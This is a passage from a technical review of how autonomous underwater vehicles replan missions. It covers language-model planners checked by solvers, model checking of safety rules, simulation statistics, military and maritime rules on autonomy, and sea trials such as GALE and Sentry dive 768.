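Another safeguard is to let a language model propose a plan but have conventional software reject it if the vehicle can't carry it out. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a design of this kind. A program called a solver checks whether the new route stays a safe distance inside the permitted area, whether the speed and sideways force are within the vehicle's limits, and whether the turns are wide enough for a damaged vehicle.

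For the last check, the solver estimates the tightest possible turn as

R = L / (2 sin δ)

where L is the vehicle's length and δ is the largest effective rudder angle. The test vehicle was 1.83 metres long. With its lower rudder missing, its tightest turn was about 10 metres in radius, which corresponds to an effective angle of only about 5 degrees.

Chen and colleagues removed the lower rudder before launching the vehicle in a lake, and deliberately gave it a route with 4-metre turns. The vehicle left the route at the first turn. After five consecutive readings more than 3 metres off course, the software prompted the language model for a new plan. The model widened the turns to 12 metres and halved the speed to 1 knot, so turning took one-twelfth of the sideways force. The plan passed all three checks the first time, and the vehicle completed its mission.

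The lake was much easier than the sea. The water was still and averaged 1.3 metres deep, the vehicle stayed within 0.3 metres of the surface, and the language model ran on a computer ashore that the vehicle reached over a mobile phone network. Chen and colleagues report one mission with the fault and one without, so the result shows the design can work but not how often it fails. SPAR is a more informative test of a language model's reliability, but LASSA is better evidence that a real vehicle can carry out a plan revised by a model.

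The fault was also less unexpected than it seems, because Chen and colleagues had measured the damaged vehicle's turning ability before the experiment and given the solver the result. If an unknown object had bent a fin at sea, the solver would have used the wrong turning limit and might have approved turns the vehicle could not make.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues also tested a sideways current and a faulty speed sensor. The language model corrected the rudder by about 11.5 degrees for the current. It also made the navigation software rely less on the faulty sensor, which cut the largest sideways position error from about 3.3 metres to 0.8. Both responses were useful, but the solver's three checks don't cover this kind of change. The software checked only that the new settings were within an acceptable range.

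A feasible plan can also be wrong. In another simulation, the language model sent the vehicle back to its recovery point after it went off course. The solver could confirm that the vehicle was able to follow the route, but it could not check whether the operators would have wanted the vehicle to return.

Checks on new plans can nevertheless make a large difference. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026) used a language model to choose a sequence of moves, such as "forward" and "left", and a physics model to calculate how long each should last. The software recalculated the remaining times after every move. When the vehicle had drifted into a state unlike those in the physics model's training data, the model sometimes wrongly predicted that the vehicle would soon arrive, and cut the rest of the plan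 short.

Buchholz and colleagues added a guard that kept the old plan if the new one was less than half as long. On the hardest underwater course, a simulated slalom, the vehicle reached its goal in every trial with the guard and in only 10% of trials without it. The guard would reject a correct plan if a favourable current really had cut the remaining time by more than half. Because the software can change only the length of each move, it cannot fix a plan in which the language model chose the wrong moves.

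Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, consider current language models unsuitable for controlling a vehicle or carrying out its mission. In their experience, replanning at sea usually means choosing between a few feasible alternatives. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, they would use language models to interpret faults and compare possible plans, and leave the final decision to an operator and validated planning software. This arrangement suits a vehicle whose operator can answer, but one that is out of contact for weeks has only the validated software to make the decision.

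## How far can each design be checked before launch?

If onboard software must decide when no operator can respond, someone has to define what makes it trustworthy. A reviewer can check four things, but a vehicle can pass three of those checks and still do something its operators would have forbidden.

| What to check | What the reviewer needs to know | With a script | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
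| Planning software | Whether it returns only plans that the domain model allows, and in time | Not needed on board, though the program that executes the script still needs testing | Needed |
| Domain model | Whether the conditions, effects and costs of each action match the real vehicle and the real sea | Seldom written down; the author's estimates of speed and battery use take its place | Needed |
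| Each plan | Whether the sequence respects the limits and serves the purpose | One plan, which people read before launch | Many plans, most of which do not exist at launch |
| Limits | Whether they are complete and correct, and whether the vehicle can detect that it is about to break one | Needed | Needed |

A script is hard to certify because its author may have left out situations the vehicle will meet. A reviewer can establish that the vehicle will turn for home when its battery falls to 20 units, but not that this is the right action in every situation. With a planner, the reviewer cannot list what the vehicle will do, and has to find an argument that covers all its possible plans at once. Planners are therefore harder to certify if the aim is to predict the vehicle's actions, but it is not obvious that scripts are easier if the aim is to show that the vehicle will cope with a month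 at sea.

### One safety rule, checked on a script

Operators can state some limits precisely enough for a computer to check them. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Two common limits look like this:

□ ¬(position in Z)

□ (battery ≥ 5)

The vehicle is never in zone Z, and its battery never falls below 5 units.

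A finite mission passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and a rule □p holds if p is true in all of them. A model checker is a program that tests this for every course the mission could take. It starts from the initial state, works out each state that could come next, tests p there, and continues until it finds no new states. If p is false anywhere, the program prints a counterexample, which is the series of steps that led to that state.

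The three surveys from earlier are small enough to check by hand. The battery holds 100 units, B costs 30, C costs 20 and the trip home costs 20. A usually costs 40 but sometimes 55. Suppose the script orders A first, then B if at least 50 units remain and C if not, and then the trip home. The battery can follow only two series, either 100, 60, 30 and 10 or 100, 45, 25 and 5. It never falls below 5, so the rule holds. If the author had forgotten the branch to C, the second series would be 100, 45, 15 and −5, and the model checker would print that series.

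The same method works on a table of exits like the Naval Postgraduate School's, provided that somebody adds the battery cost of each phase.

### The same rule, checked on a planner

A planner can do the surveys in any order. Suppose its domain model lets it start a survey only if, based on estimated energy use, the vehicle would get home with at least 5 units of battery, and that the estimate for survey A is the usual 40 units. The model then allows nine journeys, not counting those in which the vehicle goes home early with more battery left.

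| Journey | Battery after each step |
|---|---|
| A (40), B, home | 60, 30, 10 |
| A (40), C, home | 60, 40, 20 |
| A (55), C, home | 45, 25, 5 |
| B, A (40), home | 70, 30, 10 |
| B, A (55), home | 70, 15, **−5** |
| B, C, home | 70, 50, 30 |
| C, A (40), home | 80, 40, 20 |
| C, A (55), home | 80, 25, 5 |
| C, B, home | 80, 50, 30 |

The script could produce only two of these journeys, both safe. The planner could produce all nine, including one that leaves the vehicle short of home. Visiting A then B is estimated to be equal to visiting B then A in both value and resources used, so the planner might return either. A reviewer who rehearsed the mission ashore and happened to see A first would have approved the planner without seeing that going to B first is unsafe. The check therefore has to cover every plan the model allows, not only a sample of likely ones.

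The remedy is to use 55 for A when the model checks whether the vehicle may start A. A vehicle that has already done B then cannot start A, and every journey still allowed ends with at least 5 units.

If the rule holds for every plan the model allows, it does not matter how the planner searches. Reviewers do not have to understand why the software prefers one plan to another, but they still need evidence that it keeps to the model. They also need evidence that A never takes 60, which logic alone cannot provide.

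Safety rules of this kind are not enough, because a vehicle that never leaves the quay obeys both □ rules. The reviewer also has to require a rule such as ◇(home with data), which is harder to satisfy because no planner can complete a survey that the current makes impossible.

### GRAVITAS, in which the checker writes the plan

A model checker can also produce plans. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that plans this way for an undersea vehicle. It uses an existing model checker, PAT, to check whether the vehicle can reach a state in which its essential goals are complete. If it can, PAT outputs a sequence of actions that leads there, which becomes the plan. PAT can also search for the highest-scoring sequence, where the score adds a reward for each goal completed and subtracts a penalty for the energy used.

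The team used the same model for planning and checking, so they could test rules on every high-level plan the model allows. In their example, the model never produced a plan in which the vehicle hit an obstacle, ran out of battery, or surfaced within 3 distance units of a hostile vessel.

The same method can reveal conflicting goals. In one case the vehicle had to report by satellite but also avoid surfacing near a hostile vessel, and one was close by. PAT found no plan that did both until the team added an action that moved the vehicle away first. A reviewer would learn about such a conflict before launch, whereas an ordinary planner might drop one of the goals at sea without warning.

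The team tested the system on a simulated REMUS-100, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle, with three areas to survey and 60,000 units of energy. A strong opposing current appeared during the first survey, which used 23,284 units instead of the expected 14,400. The software raised its estimate of energy use by 62%, determined that the vehicle could not finish both remaining areas, and chose the one with the larger reward. It later detected that the vehicle had covered that area with one pass left, so it skipped the pass and sent the vehicle to the recovery point.

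Bride and colleagues write that the new plan, which nobody had reviewed, was "formally guaranteed to meet the mission requirements". The guarantee applies only to the model, and the model's energy estimate had just been wrong by 62% because of a current. The vehicle got home because it detected the error with plenty of battery left. If the same current had appeared on the last leg of a plan that used nearly the whole battery, the vehicle would have run out of power before finishing, even though the proof was still valid.

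The correction may also have been wrong. The software estimated that the second survey would take 27,216 units, but it took 17,411. Without the 62% increase, the estimate would have been about 16,800. Skipping the last pass explains part of the saving, but the current had probably gone too, so the vehicle may have given up the third area unnecessarily.

The published model also shows how a mistake can get into a model that everyone relies on. Before each move, the software has to confirm that the battery has enough energy. The printed condition compares the remaining energy with the distance in metres and leaves out the energy used per metre. If each metre took 2 units, a vehicle with 100 units could set off on an 80-metre leg that needs 160. This may be only a slip in the printed version, and a model checker would catch it, because the model subtracts the correct amount after the move and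 the battery would go below zero. But the checker would miss a wrong figure for energy per metre, because the condition and the subtraction would both use it.

Bride and colleagues also did not verify the separate program that draws the vehicle's smooth path between waypoints. In the printed model, each move takes the vehicle from one location to the next in a single step. A proof that the vehicle is never at an obstacle's position therefore does not rule out a collision with an obstacle between two waypoints.

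Then there is the time that exhaustive checking takes. The team measured it on a low-power computer of the kind that Australia's defence science agency fits in its own REMUS-100:

| Survey areas | Choosing the order only | Also choosing where to enter and leave each area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 3 | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.03 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 0.16 seconds | 291 seconds |

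At its cruising speed of 5.4 kilometres per hour, the vehicle would travel about 440 metres in 291 seconds, which is tolerable in open water. But the last increase, from four areas to five, multiplied the time by seven, and a month-long mission might have thirty areas.

Bride and colleagues propose a compromise for larger problems. A faster planner without guarantees generates a plan, and PAT checks that plan against the model. If the plan violates the model at any point, the software rejects it and requests another. Checking one plan is much faster than exploring them all, and an accepted plan carries the same guarantee, although it may not be the best available. Reviewers would verify the model ashore, and the vehicle would verify each plan at sea.

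### What simulated missions can support

Model checking needs a simplified model. Simulation can include waves, sensor noise and hull shape, but it tests one mission at a time.

Suppose the vehicle fails in a fraction p of missions. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

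3 / n

Three hundred runs without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single failure in n runs raises this upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The sums explain why developers depend on simulators. Three hundred 30-day missions would occupy one vehicle for almost 25 years, while a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time could finish them in nine days. They also show how little a short series of sea trials can establish. The Naval Research Laboratory's 25 clean simulated trials of goal reasoning are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and its six in Chesapeake Bay with a rate of up to 39%. (For so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and these figures come from the exact formula.)

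The bound applies only to conditions like those in the simulator. SPAR's strongest language model handled all 30 large balance faults correctly during cruise, which would support a failure rate below about 10%, but it handled only a third of such faults correctly during descent. A bound calculated correctly from cruise tests alone would have badly understated the failure rate during descent.

Simulated runs can also easily lose their independence. If ten thousand runs use the same forecast of the currents, any error in it affects all of them. A simulator that left out the drag of Sentry's methane sensor would never have shown the vehicle wandering off its lines, no matter how many times anyone ran it. And if 10% of 3,000 runs include a strong current, only 300 of them test the design in strong currents.

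A script's steps are known in advance, so simulation mainly tests whether the vehicle can carry them out. Simulating a planner also produces a sample of plans for the operators to read, and they may notice one that follows the rules but serves no purpose. Any change to the planner or its model weakens the evidence from earlier runs, so the developers have to repeat at least some of them.

### What the Pentagon asks for

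The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the policy for American weapons that can act without an operator. The edition of 25 January 2023 still appears to be in force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no newer edition seems to be public.

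The directive requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" in several areas, including that weapon systems will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, and that they will complete engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot stay within those constraints must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A submerged vehicle usually cannot obtain that input, so in practice it would have to end the engagement.

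A script can fail the directive's "function as anticipated" standard too. The directive counts "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, and a script can meet an event nobody wrote a rule for. The directive does not require a fixed route or forbid replanning, so its text does not support reading the standard as a demand for predictable steps, which would favour a script. It does, however, require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which will be more work for a planner.

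The strictest review applies, with some exceptions, to weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so an onboard planner does not automatically trigger it. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. If an operator has chosen the target and the software only plans the route there, the directive would normally class the system as semi-autonomous, which needs no senior review. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or mines, although it is less clear how it would treat a vehicle that lays mines.

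A planner could complicate the testing of later changes. Each new "operating state" may need further testing, and a change in the possible transitions between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The directive defines an operating state very broadly, as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, and a planner constantly reorders its actions. If testers treat each new order of actions as a new set of transitions, they could never finish testing a planner. They could instead approve the domain model and its limits as a whole, so that new plans within those limits would need no further tests. The second reading is more workable, but the text does not make clear which one applies.

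The directive is also vague about how much human judgment it requires. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. A War on the Rocks article by someone involved in the 2023 update calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for each use of force. If a vehicle will be out of contact, people therefore have to exercise much of that judgment before launch, when they choose its targets, areas and limits.

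In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) suggest approving vehicles somewhat as navies approve sailors, by having them qualify for particular duties. In their method, software tests the mission orders for logical coherence, a simulator then runs them, and the team repeats both steps until the orders are ready. A vehicle would qualify at one of four levels, from rescue work close to its commander up to the use of lethal force where an opponent is trying to deceive it.

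A scenario from Brutzman and colleagues shows why checking orders for contradictions is not enough. An opponent makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals, and a swarm of robots that reacts immediately attacks friendly or neutral ships. An order to attack anything emitting such signals contains no contradiction, so it could pass the check. Brutzman and colleagues prevent the attack by requiring a human to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. This safeguard depends on a working communications link, so a vehicle that has lost contact would have to hold its fire, whether it was following a script or replanning onboard.

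### What coastal states, classification societies and insurers ask for

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, scientists need another country's consent to use a research vehicle in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, or on its continental shelf. They must apply at least six months ahead and describe the project's purpose, methods, equipment, dates and precise areas. They must also tell that country immediately about any major change.

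The convention does not require a fixed route. But a submerged vehicle cannot report a change of plan immediately, so its operators must ensure that it never makes a major one. The obvious way is to enter the permitted area and dates as limits that no plan may break. A planner could then reorder the survey lines freely, but it could not send the vehicle to a more interesting site outside the area.

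The rules are stricter within the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Research there needs the coastal state's express consent, and the state can set any conditions it chooses, which could include a route. A foreign underwater vehicle that is only passing through must travel on the surface and show its flag. A planner that accounted only for distance and energy might break this rule by taking an underwater shortcut past a headland, unless someone had marked the territorial sea on its chart.

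Classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards, look mainly at the vehicle. Lloyd's Register has had a code for unmanned surface and undersea vehicles since 2017. The code sets goals for areas such as structure, power, propulsion and control, and requires the builder to show how the design meets them. A builder can show this for a vehicle with an onboard planner without specifying its route in advance, though the evidence for the control software will be harder to gather.

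Insurers care about the chance of losing the vehicle and the cost if it damages something. Their terms are set in private contracts and vary, and an underwriter can insist on an approved route. British law comes close to requiring one only when a policy covers a ship for a particular voyage and specifies the course. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, the insurer is then no longer liable once the ship leaves that course without a lawful excuse. Protecting the ship is a lawful excuse, but collecting better data is not. It is unsettled whether every small uncrewed vehicle counts as a ship, but an owner whose vehicle plans its own route would still be wise to buy cover for a period and an area instead of a voyage.

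## What have sea trials shown, and why do operators still choose fixed plans?

Research vehicles have used planners at sea since at least January 2008, and the planners have usually done what their developers hoped. But most published trials lasted hours or days, allowed people to step in, and included no scripted run for comparison. In the one series that compared a planner with ordinary steering over several weeks, the planner showed a statistically significant gain on only one measure.

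### Sampling inside a layer of sediment

MBARI first used T-REX, its planner with separate control loops, on the Dorado vehicle in Monterey Canyon in January 2008. Dorado had to find layers of suspended sediment and bring back water from inside them. These layers change depth and shape with sea conditions, so anyone scripting the mission has to guess where to trigger the sampler.

Dorado took a sample when the estimated probability that it was inside a layer reached 0.45. A threshold below one half lets the vehicle use a sample container even when it is slightly more likely to be outside the layer, which makes sense if missing the layer is worse than wasting a container. Dorado also estimated the probability that its last survey line had crossed the layer, and used that probability to set the distance to the next line.

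In the canyon survey that McGann and colleagues describe, T-REX issued 188 commands in four hours, about one every 77 seconds. The vehicle took all its samples inside the layer. It did equally well in a plume of water flowing into the bay from Elkhorn Slough, a coastal inlet. On later dives, MBARI used a revised rule to sample closer to the middle of the layer.

This is good evidence that a vehicle can follow an order such as "sample inside the layer", which a list of positions can't express. It is weaker evidence that a planner works better than a script, because nobody ran a fixed sampling pattern through the same water. A script with a trigger tied to the optical sensor might also have collected many of the samples. Dorado also rarely had to recover from a failed plan. The software did no planning 90% of the time, because the original plan left enough slack in its timings.

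### Adding to a scripted survey

Mapping a patch of sea floor often takes two dives. The vehicle first surveys the whole area, then operators recover it, study the data, and send it back to fill gaps and look closely at anything interesting. *AUV Online Mission Replanning for Gap Filling and Target Inspection* (Hernández, Vidal and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to do the survey and the follow-up in one dive. The team tested the method on AsterX, a torpedo-shaped French vehicle, in the bay of La Ciotat in October 2016.

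AsterX began with a scripted survey of an area containing a plane wreck, travelling at a depth of 10 metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. When the script ended, a second computer took over. It estimated the shape of the seabed from the sonar data and marked anything that stuck out far enough as a possible target. It also divided the area into cells and marked those with too few sonar readings as gaps.

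The computer found one possible target and two gaps. It then planned a route the vehicle could follow, since AsterX can't move sideways and has a limited rate of climb and dive. The route passed 15 metres above the highest point of the target and then covered the gaps at the original depth. AsterX completed it without surfacing for instructions. If the second computer had been too slow to take over, the first would have made the vehicle circle until the mission timer sent it to the surface.

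The vehicle followed its survey plan as written and then decided where to go next. Hernández and colleagues deliberately left gaps in some test surveys so that the software would have something to find. They did not compare the duration of the combined dive with that of the usual two dives, so the time saving is plausible but was not measured.

A survey of squid came closer to everyday scientific work. *Sensor Fusion and Autonomy as a Powerful Combination for Biological Assessment* (Moline and Benoit-Bird, 2016) describes a REMUS 600, a common commercial vehicle, fitted with two echosounders and a computer that could identify squid from their echoes. The vehicle ran 28 missions off California in 2013 and 22 in the Bahamas in July 2015, but it made full use of its adaptive response on only one of the 50, on 10 July 2015.

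On that mission, the computer checked about once a minute whether the water below held at least 100 squid longer than 20 centimetres. When more than half of the last ten readings were positive, the vehicle paused its long straight transect and swam a set of expanding boxes, the largest 750 metres across. It then surfaced for a GPS fix and resumed the transect. The boxes revealed a small cluster of squid and a change in their density that the straight line would have missed. But the vehicle was steering by compass alone, and the current pushed it south of the intended pattern.

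Moline and Benoit-Bird wrote the pattern of boxes before launch. A well-designed trigger determined when and where the vehicle started that pattern, but the vehicle did not make a new plan.

Moline and Benoit-Bird chose fixed patterns for the other 49 missions, although the software was working. They needed long transects that covered the area evenly, and they wanted the Bahamas survey to match the Californian one. If a vehicle lingers wherever squid are plentiful, its average reading will overstate how many there are unless the scientists correct for it. Scientists may therefore prefer a fixed pattern even when the vehicle can adapt.

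### A glider that got new plans at the surface

Between 24 March and 6 April 2015, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Woods Hole tested a planner with a Slocum glider at Scott Reef, off western Australia. People gave the planner a list of places to explore, with priorities, time limits and safety margins. It chose which places to visit and in what order, how close to go to the reef, and when to surface for a position fix.

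Several other vehicles were working in the same water. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers hand “cognitive” control to underwater robots*, if one of them took longer than expected in an area, the glider would stay where it was to avoid a collision, and its priorities would change. The glider also travelled safely inside the reef, where the team believed no glider had worked before.

Accounts differ on how independent the glider was. Brian Williams, the MIT professor who led the work, told MIT News that the aim was for vehicles to replan "alone, without human support". The *2017 Technical Development Progress Update*, a project report for Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies, calls the planner a "decision support system" that operators used between surfacings. The planner produced a script, and the glider carried it out. Coley's *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* also describes a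 new plan and script at each satellite contact.

The project report is probably the better source, because it explains who used the software and when. If it is right, the glider was following a script whenever it was under water, and the trial is evidence about planning with frequent contact. The team also built up to the hardest tasks over several days. They first made sure that the glider itself was reliable, then tested ways of navigating, then added route replanning and mission planning. They waited until the end to send the glider into places where operators would not normally risk one.

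The team went back to sea in September 2016 to look for oil and gas seeps in the Santa Barbara Basin, off California. The glider reached 13 of its 18 goals within the time allowed, coming within 15 metres of each, in currents of up to 80% of its speed. Against a current that strong, a glider makes only a fifth of its normal progress. This may therefore be an excellent result, but there was no scripted run to compare it with, so nobody can tell how many goals an experienced pilot would have reached.

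### Sentry dive 768

In early March 2025, DINOS-R, the planner Woods Hole is developing for Sentry, controlled a real dive for the first time. It was Sentry's 768th dive, launched from the research vessel Atlantis.

DINOS-R plans with names such as "zone A" and looks up their coordinates later. One database holds the domain model of Sentry's behaviours, and another links each name to a set of coordinates. A component called the deliberator compares the current goals with the software's estimate of the vehicle's state, and chooses behaviours to reach those goals. It gives priority to instructions from people and makes its own plan when there are none. It also monitors limits such as maximum depth and forbidden zones, and can stop a behaviour that is about to break one.

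The operators gave it a goal and no instructions on how to reach it. Thierauf prints a short version:

did_survey(zone_a) ∧ at_depth(surface)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so Sentry had to survey zone A and be back at the surface by the end of the mission. The full goal also required the right depth for a sonar survey and the release of all the weights. DINOS-R generated a four-step plan, then calculated survey lines that would cover the whole zone.

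| Step in the generated plan | What happened on the dive |
|---|---|
| Descend | Sentry descended, using a routine that engineers had written |
| Calibrate the magnetometer | The operators removed this step before the dive |
| Survey zone A along the calculated lines | Sentry followed a path from an earlier dive |
| Ascend | Sentry came up early, after the operators changed its goal |

The operators replaced the calculated path while Sentry was idling, ready for launch. Thierauf says they did this for predictability and safety. They also removed the magnetometer calibration because this dive did not need it. DINOS-R had correctly applied its model's rule that the magnetometer needs calibrating before use, but the model had no information about whether the magnetometer mattered on this dive. The unnecessary step would have wasted only a little time, and the operators could see it because the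 plan consisted of four named steps.

Sentry then carried out the edited plan, apart from some faults in its coordinate frames, the reference systems software uses to express positions and directions. The faults came from rewriting some of Sentry's basic behaviours for the new software. Thierauf regards them as irrelevant to the design, which is fair when judging the planner. An operator deciding whether to switch would still count them against the new software, because Mission Controller's code had a long record at sea and the new code had none.

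About 30 minutes before the survey was due to end, the operators tested an abort. They sent an acoustic message that changed the goal to being ready for recovery, rather than using Sentry's special abort command. DINOS-R then planned to drop the weights, turn the thrusters and wait for the ship. It put this plan ahead of the survey because the new goal came from the operators. The recovery was uneventful.

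The abort was the most novel part of the dive, because Mission Controller can't work out the steps towards a new goal. But on dive 768 people on a ship sent the new goal, and no unexpected event forced the vehicle to change its plan by itself. The path was also replaced, so the dive tested whether DINOS-R could do Mission Controller's job and take new orders. It didn't show how well DINOS-R would handle a month without orders.

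### A planner against ordinary steering

The best direct comparison comes from gliders in the North Sea. Darvariu and colleagues built their planner into GALE, a system the National Oceanography Centre used in 2025 for work with the Met Office and the University of East Anglia. One glider measured the water to improve forecasts, and two others worked north and south of a floating wind farm off Scotland. Together they spent about three months under automatic control and covered more than 1,000 kilometres.

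Each glider travelled back and forth between two points. In ordinary steering, a glider aims straight at the next point and corrects its heading whenever it surfaces. GALE could set a heading up to 40 degrees off the direct line for the first glider, and up to 90 degrees off for the others, to make use of the currents. The first glider switched between the two methods after every round trip.

| Glider | Mean time per crossing: ordinary / GALE | Mean path: ordinary / GALE |
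|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 23.1 / 22.7 hours | 22.6 / 20.5 km |
| Wind farm, north | 40.4 / 28.9 hours | 49.1 / 38.4 km |
| Wind farm, south | 21.4 / 26.8 hours | 29.3 / 33.0 km |

GALE did better with two of the three gliders and worse with the third. Darvariu and colleagues compared time, number of dives and path length for each glider. Of these nine comparisons, only the forecasting glider's shorter path was statistically significant (p = 0.041). If the comparisons were independent and GALE made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The measures are related, so the real chance is lower, but one result at 0.041 is weak evidence that GALE made a difference.

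The large gain at the northern wind-farm site is harder to interpret. For operational reasons, the gliders there used only ordinary steering at first, then only GALE, and alternated between the two only in the last two weeks or so. The tides and weather may have been more favorable in one period than in another. The figures also exclude crossings disrupted by a software upgrade, an aborted dive or a similar problem.

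In simulation, GALE was better in all nine test cases, but it had the advantage of planning with the same model of the sea that the researchers used to test it. Darvariu and colleagues sensibly present the field results as support for the simulations, not as proof on their own.

GALE's reliability is more impressive than its speed. In preliminary deployments, only about 89% of instructions reached the glider, so each set included backup waypoints for roughly the next day. Near the wind farm, the pilots drew a safe area. The planner did not account for its boundary when choosing a heading, so a fixed rule sent any glider that drifted out towards the centre. The northern glider surfaced outside its area 20% of the time.

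The comparison is also limited as evidence about scripts and planners in general. GALE ran on a server ashore and got a new position every three or four hours. It chose a heading, while people chose the two points, the depth and the type of dive. The method it was compared with could correct the vehicle's course, which a script tied to the clock can't do.

None of these trials ran an onboard planner for weeks without human help, which is when it should have its greatest advantage. Conditions were also often gentle. AsterX worked close to the surface in a bay, and the Naval Research Laboratory tested goal reasoning in calm water. The gliders faced stronger currents, but operators could send them new instructions several times a day. SG196 operated without human help for much longer, spending 233 days under Arctic ice, but it followed a simple rule.

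### What the experts blamed

Engineers noticed long ago that adaptive planning worked in trials but then went unused. *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control* (Brito, Bose and colleagues, 2012) attributes this to the complicated mathematics and, perhaps more importantly, the lack of numerical risk estimates. From October 2012, the group put the question to 25 experts with a combined 237 years of experience.

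Each expert divided 100% of their confidence among five explanations, then divided some of those shares among more specific causes. For example, if an expert gave 40% to uncertainty about how the vehicle would behave and attributed 60% of that share to a lack of trials, then a lack of trials received 24% overall.

Uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour came first among the five explanations, with a mean of 37%, and 14 of the 25 experts thought it the most likely. Among the specific causes, too few demonstration trials led with 23.7%, followed by small benefits with 18.1%. The experts' jobs made a difference:

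| Cause (mean confidence, %) | All 25 | Managers | Engineers | Technologists | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstration trials | 23.7 | 23.8 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
| Benefits too small | 18.1 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 26.7 | 5.0 |
| Technology too complex | 12.4 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 28.9 |

Researchers, several of whom develop such systems, gave little weight to the possibility that the benefits are small, while technologists considered this the most likely cause. Each group had only four or five members, so the difference may not mean much. One researcher assigned 100% to a failure to understand the technology, which alone adds 20 points to the average of a group of five. Legal uncertainty received only 5.8% overall, but none of the experts were lawyers.

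Harris and colleagues cite Brito's work for a slightly different share for unpredictable behaviour, 39.7%. This probably comes from an earlier round with nine experts, who gave 26% to too few trials and 14% to a lack of risk assessment. Those two causes make up uncertainty about behaviour and total 40%. Either way, the number is the experts' average confidence in an explanation, not the share of operators who worry about unpredictable vehicles.

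The experts' comments explain the preference for scripts better than the percentages do. One asked why a scientist who needs a map would risk losing it when an ordinary planned mission can produce one. Another estimated that at least 75% of dives are standard mapping patterns, which gain little from adaptive planning. Ship time is expensive, so a scientist with a few days at sea has a strong reason to use software that has worked before.

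An engineer who had worked on Sirius, an Australian vehicle that photographs the sea floor, said the team had adaptive software but never fully used it at sea. The team's sponsors were happy with a regular grid of good photographs. Getting to the site and back took so long that a shorter dive would have saved little time, and the team rarely had ship time just for testing. The engineer thought the benefits would be much more compelling for fleets or long-endurance vehicles.

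A hypothetical example shows how cautious a sensible operator might be. Suppose a planner collects 10% more useful data per dive than a script, and losing the vehicle means losing as much as 100 dives' worth of data. The planner is then worth using only if it adds less than about one loss per 1,000 dives. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 dives without a loss, by the 3/n rule, and Sentry has made fewer than 800 dives in more than 15 years. If the worst outcome were a single wasted dive, the planner could fail on up to 9% of dives and still match the script, and 33 dives without a failure would be enough to show that it was reliable enough.

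This calculation favours trying planners first on cheap vehicles in open water, where a mistake does little harm. It also shows why trials remain scarce. Operators want a record of success before they use a planner, but they can build that record only by using one.

### Use since 2020

The survey is now 14 years old, and computers have since become smaller and cheaper. Even so, Harris and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many operators still preferred simple scripted surveys, in which the vehicle travels back and forth like someone mowing a lawn. *From Detection to Direction* (Somers, 2025), written during a summer at MBARI, still describes having to program a vehicle's path in advance as a constraint on exploring the middle depths of the ocean. The project aimed to let one of MBARI's long-range vehicles steer towards *Nanomia septata*, a relative of jellyfish, when onboard software recognised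 it in camera images.

T-REX was not widely adopted beyond Monterey Bay. Thierauf attributes this to its specialised modelling language, which few people knew. DINOS-R uses Python, which is widely known, partly to avoid this problem. Woods Hole is also building a web interface so that scientists can plan their own missions, and intends to release the software for other vehicles. In 2025 DINOS-R was still under development, and Sentry still used Mission Controller for routine work.

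Ordinary vehicles have gained more limited forms of adaptation. In *New AUV Adaptive Behaviors for Subsea Data Exfiltration* (2019), Packard, Collins and colleagues added behaviours to the REMUS vehicle's own software to monitor the vehicle's health and mission progress. Operators can use additions like these without giving up the script.

GALE is the clearest case of a planner doing regular work for people who wanted the data. The National Oceanography Centre introduced it in stages. At first, GALE sent instructions to a software-only "shadow" glider, and pilots checked them. Next, the pilots copied approved instructions to the real glider by hand. GALE then took control during working hours, and later around the clock. By May 2025, the pilots were comfortable just monitoring it.

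The centre had a practical reason to persist, because manual piloting accounts for about 18% of the cost of a glider campaign and nobody can watch every surfacing of a vehicle that comes up several times a day for months. One of the 25 experts had predicted this, arguing that long programmes run from land had more reason to try autonomy and less to lose by it. The same step-by-step approach would be much harder with a vehicle that is out of contact for a month, because its pilots could not check each new plan before it took effect.

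## Can a vehicle adapt and still keep to an approved plan?

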